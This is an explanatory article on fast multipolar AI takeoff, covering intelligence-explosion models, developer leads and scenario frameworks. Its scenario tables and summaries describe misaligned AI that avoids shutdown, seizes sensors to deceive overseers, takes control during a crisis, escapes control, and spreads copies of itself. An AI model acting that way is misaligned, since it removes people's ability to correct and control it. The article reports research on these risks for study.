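# Fast multipolar takeoff: risks when several developers' AI systems advance rapidly at the same time

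## Takeoff speed, the number of leading systems, and why the two were linked

A takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long it would last and how many AI systems, or how many of the companies and governments that build them, would hold decisive power at the end. In a fast multipolar takeoff, several developers' systems make this transition within days to months, close enough in time that none gains control over the others. According to the best-known early analysis, this combination is very unlikely because a fast takeoff would almost always leave a single winner.

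A takeoff counts as fast if it lasts days to months, which is too short for legislatures, regulators and armies to respond at their usual pace. A slow one takes years or decades. Definitions vary, however. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the source of much of the field's vocabulary, reserves "fast" for minutes, hours or days (a later chapter includes weeks) and calls a takeoff of months or years "moderate".

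Polarity is the number of systems or projects that hold decisive power after the takeoff, with one in a unipolar outcome and several in a multipolar one. A project wins outright if it gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is one large enough to let it take control of the world. A project could have this advantage without using it. Bostrom points out that the United States may have had something close to it between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and did not try to rule the world.

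Speed and polarity combine in four ways. In a fast unipolar takeoff, one company's system might go from human level to far beyond it in ten days while the nearest rival is still a year from human level, and the company might then use its system to shut the rival down. In a fast multipolar takeoff, three companies in two countries might reach human level in the same week, advance together for two months, and end up able to block one another. A slow unipolar takeoff might run for twenty years inside a single state-backed project that buys up or outlaws every competitor. A slow multipolar takeoff would look more like the spread of industry in the nineteenth century, with dozens of firms and governments improving their machines over decades, copying each other, and none getting far ahead.

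### How AI research could speed itself up

The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is the intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from this argument.

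*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the modern version. Its authors include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies automating AI R&D. The paper focuses on software, meaning the algorithms, data, code and training methods behind an AI system. A developer can use improved software for further research almost immediately, whereas better chips must first be manufactured. A feedback loop starts when AI systems become good enough at research to add to the developer's effective workforce. The larger workforce finds improvements that make the next system more capable, or cheaper to run. The same computers can then support more or better artificial researchers, who find further improvements.

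That workforce could be far larger than the thousands of people the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. A model produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person eight hours, so those computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. This assumes that an AI system as good as a human expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems do, and that assumption could easily be wrong.

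Parts of the loop are already running. Anthropic reports that AI wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. AI was doing 1% of Anthropic's research and development with only broad human oversight in March 2026, and 26% by August. Chan and colleagues judge that the resulting productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably getting close.

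Whether a fully automated loop would accelerate depends largely on the returns to research effort, r, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research labour doubles once. If r is 1.5 and the AI workforce grows in step with software quality, doubling the workforce produces one and a half doublings of quality. That more than doubles the workforce again, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is 1, the pace stays steady. If r is below 1, good ideas become scarce faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows.

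The algebra behind this is short. Let A be software quality and E the effective amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues write

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where λ reflects how much extra researchers help (they get in each other's way) and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Under full automation E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises as A rises whenever λ is larger than β, and r is simply λ/β.

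Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, based on historical data, range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. Averaging the three gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, as recent measurements of training efficiency suggest, the second takes about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

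The result holds only if r stays at its current value and no other bottleneck emerges, and the estimates of r are imprecise. For two of the three subfields, the 90% credible interval extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38, so the feedback loop could die out. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. The historical data also come from years when computing power grew very fast, so some gains attributed to software may have come from bigger computers. On the other hand, most estimates are biased downward because they exclude improvements that developers make to a model after its initial training. In any case, r must eventually drop below 1 as software nears physical limits. Forethought, a research group, put the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%.

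Even at face value, 17 months is longer than a fast takeoff. The estimate supports a fast takeoff only if most of the progress from human level to far beyond it happens in the later, steeper part of the curve.

### What could hold the loop back

Diminishing returns are the friction that r already measures. Three more sit outside the calculation.

Compute is probably the most contested obstacle to a software-driven explosion. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and better software does not add to the hardware those experiments run on. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that a software-driven explosion is impossible. The obstacle is smaller if small experiments can predict what will work at large scale. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and ask for more data. Training data is a similar concern. The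 supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace past 2028, although models now learn mathematics and coding largely from their own attempts, which a computer can check.

Tasks that resist automation could also slow progress. If AI does nearly all of a research project in an hour and a person needs a week for the remainder, the project still takes about a week. Economic modelling suggests that sufficiently rapid automation of both software and hardware research could overcome this bottleneck, but nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate or how much they would slow progress.

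Large training runs can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) models how such delays affect growth. Gains compound once per improvement cycle, so progress can accelerate for as long as developers keep shortening the cycle. If the cycle has a minimum length and each one improves the system by a constant percentage, growth settles into a steady exponential, though it might be an extremely fast one. Developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, but it is unclear how far that would go.

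AI researchers weigh these frictions very differently. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, eleven of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Sixteen raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least eleven people held both views. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself. Limits on compute came up in eleven interviews and limits on data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between running experiments and knowing which ones are worth running, and often expected the second to be harder for AI.

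The split was partly between industry and academia. Current company researchers mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough. Company staff have seen earlier objections fail first-hand, but they may also be biased, because they chose to work there and their employers have investors to impress. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited and did not sample at random, so the counts can't be generalized to the profession. The interviews also took place before the sharp rise in automation that Anthropic reported for 2026.

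In six transcripts, participants worried that whoever automates research first could gain power by advancing too fast for anyone else to catch up. In three transcripts, which may overlap with those six, participants expected departing employees, espionage and parallel discovery to spread the knowledge anyway.

### Why speed seemed to leave one winner

In 2014, Bostrom described a system's rate of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to being improved. Past a crossover point, the system supplies most of the design effort, so each gain in ability helps produce the next. He concluded that a takeoff, if one occurred, would probably be explosive.

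He argued that if a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts, so it will face no equal. If it takes many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, with none ever far enough ahead to dominate. He thought takeoffs of intermediate length could go either way.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, also writing in 2014, agreed that a slow takeoff was more likely to end with many powers, because commercial developers would license copies of their systems for various uses and competitors would have time to catch up. This argument doesn't show that a fast takeoff would eliminate competitors. Still, people continued to link takeoff speed to the number of leading systems. Kokotajlo (2019) reported hearing people argue on several occasions that AI would advance continuously across many projects, like the Industrial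 Revolution, and so produce no single winner.

Forethought links takeoff speed to the number of leading systems in another way. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone, the type that could be most sudden, would concentrate power in whoever owns the AI chips and algorithms. One that also needed better chips and new factories would involve firms and countries across the semiconductor supply chain.

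Bostrom's timing argument assumes that the gap between projects is longer than the takeoff. As evidence, he estimated how far the runner-up trailed the leader in six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb, the satellite launcher and the intercontinental missile. The delays were very roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. All of these are longer than a takeoff of a few days. But if the takeoff lasted five months, which would still overwhelm most institutions, three of the six runners-up would have started their own before the leader finished. Some of the apparent link between speed and concentration therefore comes from how narrowly he defined "fast".

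He expected surveillance and globalisation to shorten such gaps, but only partly, since a rival that sees a better method may need many months to switch to it. A reader of *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) online reading guide to the chapter, objected that a government able to copy the leader's code could just run it. Another reader replied that the government might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost, and might lack the right computers to run the code.

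Grace's guide also includes an objection from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that new technologies normally spread because their owners gain most by selling them widely. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Grace added that before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from outside it, which suggests that the outside world is improving about as quickly.

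Two hypothetical cases illustrate the premise. In the first, the leading project is three months ahead and its takeoff lasts two weeks, so it finishes about eleven weeks before its rival begins. In the second, the lead is one week and the takeoff lasts three months, so the two projects advance together for about twelve weeks. Both takeoffs are fast, but the second is slower, so someone who links fast takeoff to a single leader could still attribute the difference to speed. If the leads are swapped, however, the two-week takeoffs overlap for a week and the three-month takeoffs don't overlap at all, so speed alone can't explain the difference.

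| Gap between projects | Length of takeoff | Time both projects spend taking off together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 weeks | None |
| 1 week | 3 months | About 12 weeks |
| 1 week | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| 3 months | 3 months | None |

If the gaps are swapped, the faster takeoff is the one with two projects, so you can't tell from speed alone whether a takeoff will involve one project or two.

Projects whose takeoffs overlap may still finish with unequal capabilities. Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. Bostrom gives an example in which takeoff lasts one year and the leader starts six months ahead. Each project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to complete the rapid improvement that follows. The leader therefore finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover, which Bostrom thinks is enough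 time to disable the follower permanently.

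## Frameworks that cross takeoff speed with polarity

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch put the four combinations of speed and polarity into a table. He left the unipolar cells empty because they were outside his subject, and filled the multipolar cells with stories in which humanity dies out without any single person, company or AI system being the cause.

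| | Unipolar | Multipolar |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | Left out | Companies automate over several years until people no longer control the economy |
| Fast takeoff | Left out | A war that starts with a false alarm; an automated economy that forms within months |

Critch was more interested in "robust agent-agnostic processes" than in speed. These processes tend to reach the same result whoever carries out each step, and he thinks they can arise at any speed. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up. People can swap places at the front without changing where the group is going. Competition between companies could work the same way, with the pressure to automate continuing whichever firm or AI system leads. In that case, fixing or shutting down one system would not prevent the harm, and might be harder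 than changing the conditions under which all of them compete.

Critch still thinks the fast stories deserve separate treatment, partly because very rapid change could catch people off guard. They also have the highest proportion of automated decisions, with software making choices that managers or officers would make in a slower story, so a computer scientist has more chance to specify exactly what happens. He suggests that some researchers may find it easiest to work out how to prevent the fast version first, and then see what changes when people carry out parts of it more slowly. That approach is a good reason to study fast multipolar takeoffs even if they are unlikely. Critch takes no position on how quickly his economic story could unfold, though he finds it plausible that several agents would be trading or fighting whatever the pace.

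### Seven takeover scenarios

Another framework from 2021 sorts seven prominent scenarios of AI takeover by speed, polarity and type of misalignment. A takeover here means that AI systems whose goals are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. A scenario counts as fast if AI capabilities jump well ahead of what past progress would suggest.

The framework distinguishes two types of misalignment. In outer misalignment, developers train a system on a poor objective, such as maximising production, and the system learns it. In inner misalignment, the system learns some other goal during training, such as avoiding shutdown.

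| Scenario | What happens | Speed | Polarity | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | One system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's | Fast | Unipolar | Outer or inner, in two versions |
| Flash economy | Several systems become superintelligent within months and take over production | Fast | Multipolar | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Systems pursue measurable targets while people gradually lose influence | Slow | Multipolar | Outer |
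| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Systems make the world look good to their overseers, eventually by seizing the sensors | Slow | Multipolar | Outer |
| Production web | Automated companies maximise output and use up resources people need to live | Slow | Multipolar | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Influence-seeking systems take control during a crisis | Slow | Multipolar | Inner |
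| Soft takeoff leading to a decisive strategic advantage | One of many systems pulls ahead and defeats the rest | Slow | Unipolar | Outer or inner |

The flash economy is the only one of the seven scenarios that is both fast and multipolar. Each unipolar combination also has only one scenario, the brain in a box for fast takeoff (counting its two versions as one) and the soft takeoff for slow. The other four scenarios are slow and multipolar.

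The definition of takeover also excludes Critch's other fast story, the flash war, in which a false alarm starts the fighting and no AI system is trying to take control. Because the classification covers only misaligned systems, it omits such catastrophes regardless of how likely they are.

A follow-up to this classification produced four more scenarios by varying the strength of competition, the quality of human decisions, the abilities a takeover requires, and how well developers can correct misbehaviour piecemeal. Two of the new scenarios involve AI systems fighting each other. All four build on slow scenarios, so the follow-up added none to the fast multipolar cell. But it didn't vary speed, so this is weak evidence about whether a faster version is plausible.

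The follow-up also found that slow and fast stories rest on different assumptions. A slow story has to explain why companies and governments keep using dangerous systems for years despite accidents, usually by assuming intense competitive pressure. A fast story does not need this explanation because nobody has time to respond, but its AI systems must be able to take control from a weaker starting position. The flash economy falls in between, because its systems have some months to build their own facilities before they take over. Unlike the brain in a box, it also assumes that the crucial breakthrough leaks, or that its discoverers share it, before one group can monopolise it.

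### Splitting speed into separate questions

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021) divides the subject more finely. It is part of a project that models disagreements about AI risk as a network of questions, where the answer to one changes the probable answers to others. Its reference point is high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information processing that people do.

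The model covers four questions. The first is whether there will be an intelligence explosion, and the second is whether capabilities will jump around the human level for some other reason (a "discontinuity"). The third is how fast the economy will grow once the technology has matured, and the fourth is whether many comparably powerful systems will share the resulting capability. The table below gives the model's interpretation of the views of three people and a generic sceptic. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI risk theorist and Robin Hanson is an economist.

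| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth | Ever faster, with no significant doublings along the way | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year along the way | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
| Many comparable systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

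Three of the four views involve many comparable systems, but those three differ widely on speed. Hanson expects neither an explosion nor a jump, yet in his scenario the economy doubles in weeks or months, compared with about 23 years at 3% annual growth. Legislatures would struggle to keep up with that economy even if no AI system ever improved itself explosively.

In the model, a discontinuity makes concentration highly likely because one project will presumably reach it first. Such a jump could come from a missing piece that makes everything else work. A brain emulation that is 99% finished, for example, presumably has far less than 99% of a brain's abilities. A jump could also come from a single breakthrough, if very few remain to be made. The flash economy scenario also includes a jump, but it assumes that the breakthrough spreads, so there is no single winner.

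Several other influences on polarity have little to do with speed. High fixed costs keep competitors out. If AI systems improve greatly with extra hardware, a leader can reinvest its profits in chips and extend its lead. But if AI systems can easily trade code or learned knowledge, advantages spread.

Speed matters indirectly, through imitation, secrecy and the treatment of rivals. Laggards do better if copying is easier than discovering, but a fast takeoff gives them less time to copy. Fast growth also makes a discovery more valuable to use in-house than to sell, which encourages secrecy. Leaders may also destroy or absorb their competitors, which in the model is more likely during a race.

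So speed does not directly determine polarity in this model. Even in an intelligence explosion, progress could accelerate uniformly, so that no project could pull ahead. A faster takeoff still tends to produce fewer winners in the model, because AI development would probably speed up more than the rest of society, but the size of this effect is highly uncertain.

Issa Rice's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* sets out the views of five people, including Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, on whether the world changes significantly before AI reaches a critical threshold, whether there is an intelligence explosion, whether there is a discontinuity, and whether a single project can get massively ahead. Christiano and Kokotajlo have the same answers to the first three questions (yes, yes and no). They differ only on the last, where Kokotajlo's entry has a single winner and Christiano's doesn't.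 Their views suggest that an intelligence explosion without a discontinuity is compatible with either polarity. But the entries are tentative. Rice notes that Kokotajlo has several scenarios in mind and that his row needs splitting, and is unsure how Hanson's view differs from Christiano's.

One of Rice's definitions of a discontinuity rules out a multipolar jump, because it requires one project to suddenly have much more advanced AI than everyone else in the world combined. If three companies made the same leap in the same week, their leap would not count as a discontinuity.

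### Three meanings of "fast"

These frameworks define "fast takeoff" differently. Some writers mean a sudden jump in capability on the way to human-level AI. Others mean a short time between human-level AI and AI far beyond it, which is what "days to months" refers to. Still others mean rapid economic growth.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano defines takeoff speed by economic growth, calling a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes a fuller version in which an eight-year doubling also precedes a two-year one, and so on. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would involve growth far faster than normal.

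A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, illustrates his boundary between slow and fast takeoff with a calculation. Suppose AI can fully substitute for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. When AI output equals human output, the total is 2 (in units of human output). A year later it is 1 + 3 = 4, the first one-year doubling. Four years before AI caught up, its output was 1/81 of the human level, so the total almost doubled over those four years. A little growth in human output takes it past double, so the takeoff just qualifies as slow.

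If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only one eighth of human output. Total output then goes from 1.125 to 2.25 times human output in a year. Before that year, AI had added only an eighth to the economy, so no four-year doubling had occurred and the takeoff is fast.

Christiano was never certain of slow takeoff, though he is now associated with it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. The comment with the calculation raises an earlier estimate from 30% to 40–50%.

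*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes the terminology. Its author had long assumed that a slow takeoff took more calendar time, but people often used "slow" to mean smooth progress. The author weakly expects smooth progress to be quicker on average because AI would be helping to improve AI throughout.

A commenter on that post gives examples in which the three meanings don't coincide. Suppose the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ computing operations to train and superintelligence takes 10³⁴, about three times as many. Developers who kept scaling up could get from one to the other in a year, without any jump. The commenter also doubts that global growth would reach even 25% a year before AI is far beyond human ability, if software improvements alone drive the explosion and developers don't deliberately slow down. AI could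 then pass quickly through the human range of ability before economic statistics showed much change.

Durations cause trouble of their own. A three-month takeoff is fast if the limit is months, but moderate in Bostrom's scheme. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a slow takeoff as gradual improvement over months or years, so it would call the same three months slow. The textbook does at least treat speed, continuity and polarity as separate factors, along with how similar the AI systems are to one another. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* instead compares a "slow, continuous" takeoff with a "fast, discontinuous" one, so a takeoff that is short but smooth drops out of the comparison. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI.)

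One commenter on the terminology post would rather ask whether a takeoff is concentrated in one project or distributed across many than ask how fast it is. The commenter says that people who ask why speed matters often get an answer about the concentration of power. The commenter's question is useful, but it can replace the question about speed only if fast takeoffs are concentrated and slow ones are distributed, and a fast multipolar takeoff is both fast and distributed.

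The different meanings matter most for classifying Christiano's own view. He expects an intelligence explosion and no single winner. If the takeoff begins when AI first transforms the economy, it lasts for years (one commenter puts his expectation at perhaps five to ten) and belongs in the slow multipolar cell. But if it begins at roughly human-level AI, the economy may already be doubling every year or faster by then, and the rest of the takeoff could take only months. Under the duration meaning, it would then be a fast multipolar takeoff, even though he and nearly everyone else call it slow.

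The case for moving Christiano isn't conclusive. Another commenter guesses that he expects people to have become so much better at working with AI by that stage that they could keep up with the final acceleration. In that case, institutions might still manage to respond even though the last phase would be short.

### Rarely discussed or judged unlikely?

Researchers may say little about a scenario because they think it is improbable, or because they have spent their time on others. A survey from August 2020 shows that the attention a scenario gets does not always match how probable researchers think it is. The organisers contacted 135 researchers, mostly at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. The organisers asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future, and to estimate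 how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause.

| Scenario | Average probability, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| Several AI systems learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically | 16% |
| AI systems pursue easy-to-measure goals and people lose influence | 18% |
| War worsened by AI, or deliberate misuse of AI | 26% together |
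| Anything else | 25% |

The figures for war and misuse need some caution. The organisers' summary puts the average for each of the five named scenarios between 15% and 18%, which would put war and misuse together at 30% or more. The medians were lower, at 10–12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for everything else.

Respondents as a group rated the five named scenarios about equally likely, but the organisers noted that the scenario with a single dominant system had received far more scrutiny than the others. Respondents also disagreed widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and the median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Researchers in the field had not agreed that multipolar catastrophes were unlikely.

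None of the options described a fast multipolar takeoff, so the survey gives no probability for one. A respondent worried about something like the flash economy might have chosen the option about easy-to-measure goals, which did not specify a speed. The war option required deliberate human action as the immediate cause, so a respondent who feared a war started by malfunctioning machines would have had to choose "anything else". The survey also predates Critch's stories.

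Some people have given reasons to think a fast, multipolar takeoff is unlikely, such as Bostrom's timing argument and the expectation that one project would reach a jump before the rest. Both are weaker if rivals are close together and can easily copy each other.

Other evidence shows only that writers have mostly focused on other questions. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* observes that most plausible scenarios for AGI within about two to five years lean heavily towards one centre of power. In these scenarios, a government works closely with companies or nationalises them, or a single system escapes control. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, offers policymakers five scenarios for advanced AI and lists rapid takeoff and geopolitical competition as different pathways. It may have separated them to keep each scenario simple, without implying that the two can't occur together.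 According to Lu and Ghiberdic (2026), most alignment research evaluates individual models in isolation. They built an interactive simulation of competition between AI companies partly to address that gap.

At least one detailed scenario combines a fast takeoff with close competitors. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three American companies are within a month of each other at the start of 2027, and a Chinese company is more than six months behind. The first superhuman AI researcher arrives in September, and by December several powerful systems with different goals are competing. The scenario revises the group's earlier *AI 2027*, in which one company dominated the American race, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* considers a fast takeoff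 highly plausible.

The author expects a close race to have three main effects. Companies would put less of their computing power into safety for fear of falling behind. They would release powerful models sooner to attract customers and investment, which could alert the public and governments to the danger. With more companies at the frontier, AI systems would also be more varied, so it would be more likely both that at least one is aligned and that at least one is misaligned. The author is unsure whether this variety helps overall, since aligned systems might neutralise the misaligned ones or lose to them.

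However, the scenario only partly illustrates evenly matched developers staying in contention. Two of the American companies merge in October, and in November the government sells most of the third's computing power to the merged company. Several systems remain in contention largely because China steals the leading American model, which then spreads copies of itself to other countries.

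## Whether a developer's lead survives rapid acceleration

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to take over the world, even in a takeoff spread over several years, which would seem to give every developer time to keep up. He accepted Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and put the chance of such an advantage in that future at 30% or more.

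His evidence comes from military history, though he admits he is no historian. He thinks that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, Germany's 1939 forces, sent back to 1910, would probably have won a war against everyone else combined. If a 30-year lead was enough at that pace, a three-year lead should be enough when everything moves 10 times faster, and a lead of about four months should be enough when everything moves 100 times faster.

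Kokotajlo proposed a simple model to answer the common objection that no single project could out-invent the rest of the world. In it, each project discovers ideas and either publishes them or keeps them private. Everyone can use the published ideas, and a project with more ideas finds new ones faster. The leader has everyone else's published ideas plus the largest private stock, so it can pull away from the runner-up without producing most of the world's ideas.

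Rivals can still get a developer's private ideas through leaks, spies and products they can copy. He expected these channels to speed up far less than research, because they would still depend on people working in ordinary companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Rivals might also pool their research against the leader. He thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, since AI progress depends so much on a few people talking face to face, and a successful coalition would be another project that could win.

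In his example, the leader starts one year ahead, and leaks cut the lead to six months midway through the takeoff. At 10 to 100 times the historical pace, six months equals 5 to 50 years of industrial-era progress (he wrote 15 to 150). The low end is well short of the 30 years his argument requires.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

A few months later, he realised that a key step was wrong. He had treated a lead in private ideas as a clock-time lead, which is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level.

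He explained the difference with two identical cars joining a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows from about 30 metres at 10 metres a second to about 90 metres at 30 metres a second, but the second car is still three seconds behind. Similarly, if every project keeps all its ideas private, the leader's capability lead (how much more capable it is at a given moment) grows while its clock-time lead stays the same.

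Developers share much of their research. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of what accelerates the leader also accelerates the follower. The leader's technical advantage then grows only slightly, while the follower needs less and less time to cover the same distance, so the lead shrinks when measured in calendar time. Keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff that is ten times faster would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

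Suppose a leader has 30 ideas that its follower lacks. If the field finds 10 ideas a month, the follower needs three months to make up the difference. If the field speeds up to 100 ideas a month, the follower needs about nine days.

If a developer's lead stays the same number of months, its capability advantage becomes much larger as progress accelerates. If the leader is L months ahead and capability doubles every D months, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower.

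| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a three-month lead | Leader's advantage with a nine-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 times | 1.02 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.07 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 1.23 times |

These two effects can cancel out. If the field finds 10 ideas a month and capability doubles once a year, each doubling takes 120 ideas. A developer with 30 private ideas is then three months ahead of its rivals and a quarter of a doubling more capable, which is a ratio of 1.19. If everything speeds up tenfold, the same 30 ideas still give a ratio of 1.19. The leader pulls further ahead in capability only if its private stock grows, and the stock would have to grow tenfold to keep the lead at three months.

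Whether a gap between two developers counts as "nearly the same time" depends on how fast capability doubles. If it doubles every year, developers three months apart are close rivals, but if it doubles every month, the leader's system could be far beyond human experts when the other developer's system only matches them.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models AI development with and without an agreement on restraint, distinguishes "calendar lag" from "catch-up time". Calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work and remain ahead, which is the clock-time lead as defined here. The two are equal if the follower advances at the same pace as the leader did, but a follower that learns from the leader can make the same progress faster. If the leader took six months to make its latest discoveries and the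 follower can copy them in two, the calendar lag is six months and the clock-time lead is two months.

He still believed that a lead of four months to three years would be decisive if a project could keep it. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. But he gave up the claim that a leader would probably keep or extend its lead just by hoarding ideas. When a commenter asked whether the power to take over might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, he said it might, and that his model was crude on this point.

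### Why a lead might grow

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from people who expect a small lead to become permanent, a view it calls the "dominance doctrine". The central claim is that once AI systems do most AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. Anthropic predicted in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion.

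Aschenbrenner's claim is compatible with a lead that stays the same length in time, because the leader can finish a short takeoff before the follower begins its own. The follower then finishes after the same delay, unless the leader has used that time to attack and stop it. The pitch deck makes a stronger claim, which requires either such an attack or a leader that improves faster than the follower does when it reaches the same level.

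People who say that small differences "compound" don't always distinguish a head start from a faster rate of improvement. A developer with only a head start improves faster today because it is further along the same curve, and the follower will improve just as fast when it reaches that point. A difference in rate is more serious. Suppose two developers start level, and one doubles its capability every month while the other takes 10% longer. After a year, the first has doubled 12 times and the second almost 11 times, so the first is about twice as capable and about five weeks ahead. The lead keeps growing if both rates hold.

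Closed laboratories could produce such a difference. If a company uses its best system only for its own research, the gains feed back into that company alone. Its competitors see finished products but not the methods behind them.

Computing power is probably a more dependable advantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Most of an AI company's compute goes to experiments, so a company with more compute can test more ideas. Some methods, including the transformer design behind today's language models, also bring larger gains at larger scale. Once AI systems do the research, a company with ten times the compute can also run ten times as many of them. Epoch AI expects this to matter much more in the next few years, and it could widen the capability gap even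 if the compute gap stayed the same.

Some people conclude that an intelligence explosion will leave only one dominant system, even without a sudden jump, because small differences in research ability will compound. They think several leading systems can coexist for long only if automating research never produces an explosion. They consider that unlikely, because running AI systems takes little compute compared with training them, and AI systems doing research would notice easy improvements that people had missed.

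This conclusion assumes that each system's improvements mostly benefit that system. If competitors can use them too, an intelligence explosion could advance several systems together. Advanced systems might also agree to slow down to avoid the risk of building successors they couldn't control. Such a takeoff might still seem very fast to people.

### How followers catch up

Copying reduces a lead only if it helps the follower more than the leader, and Epoch AI finds that many kinds of copying help both. Researchers move from rich companies to poorer ones, but also in the other direction, often for much higher pay. Leading companies also read the papers and study the open models that their competitors release.

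Developers can imitate each other's advances, often quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced similar models within months, some using several times less training compute. Just knowing that something is possible can persuade others to put serious effort into rediscovering it.

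However, copying a leader's methods within months may be too slow in a fast takeoff. A seven-month delay leaves the follower behind by a factor of 1.5 if capability doubles every year, and by a factor of 128 if it doubles every month. Even a company that learned a method immediately might need a three-month training run to use it. AI systems could also speed up copying, so a delay that was seven months in the past could be shorter during a takeoff, as long as copying sped up more than discovery did.

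Distillation, as AI companies loosely use the word, means training one model on another's output. It probably helps followers more than any other legal method, because they can use the results of an expensive training run without paying for it. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could reduce the compute needed for broadly similar ability several-fold, but not tenfold.

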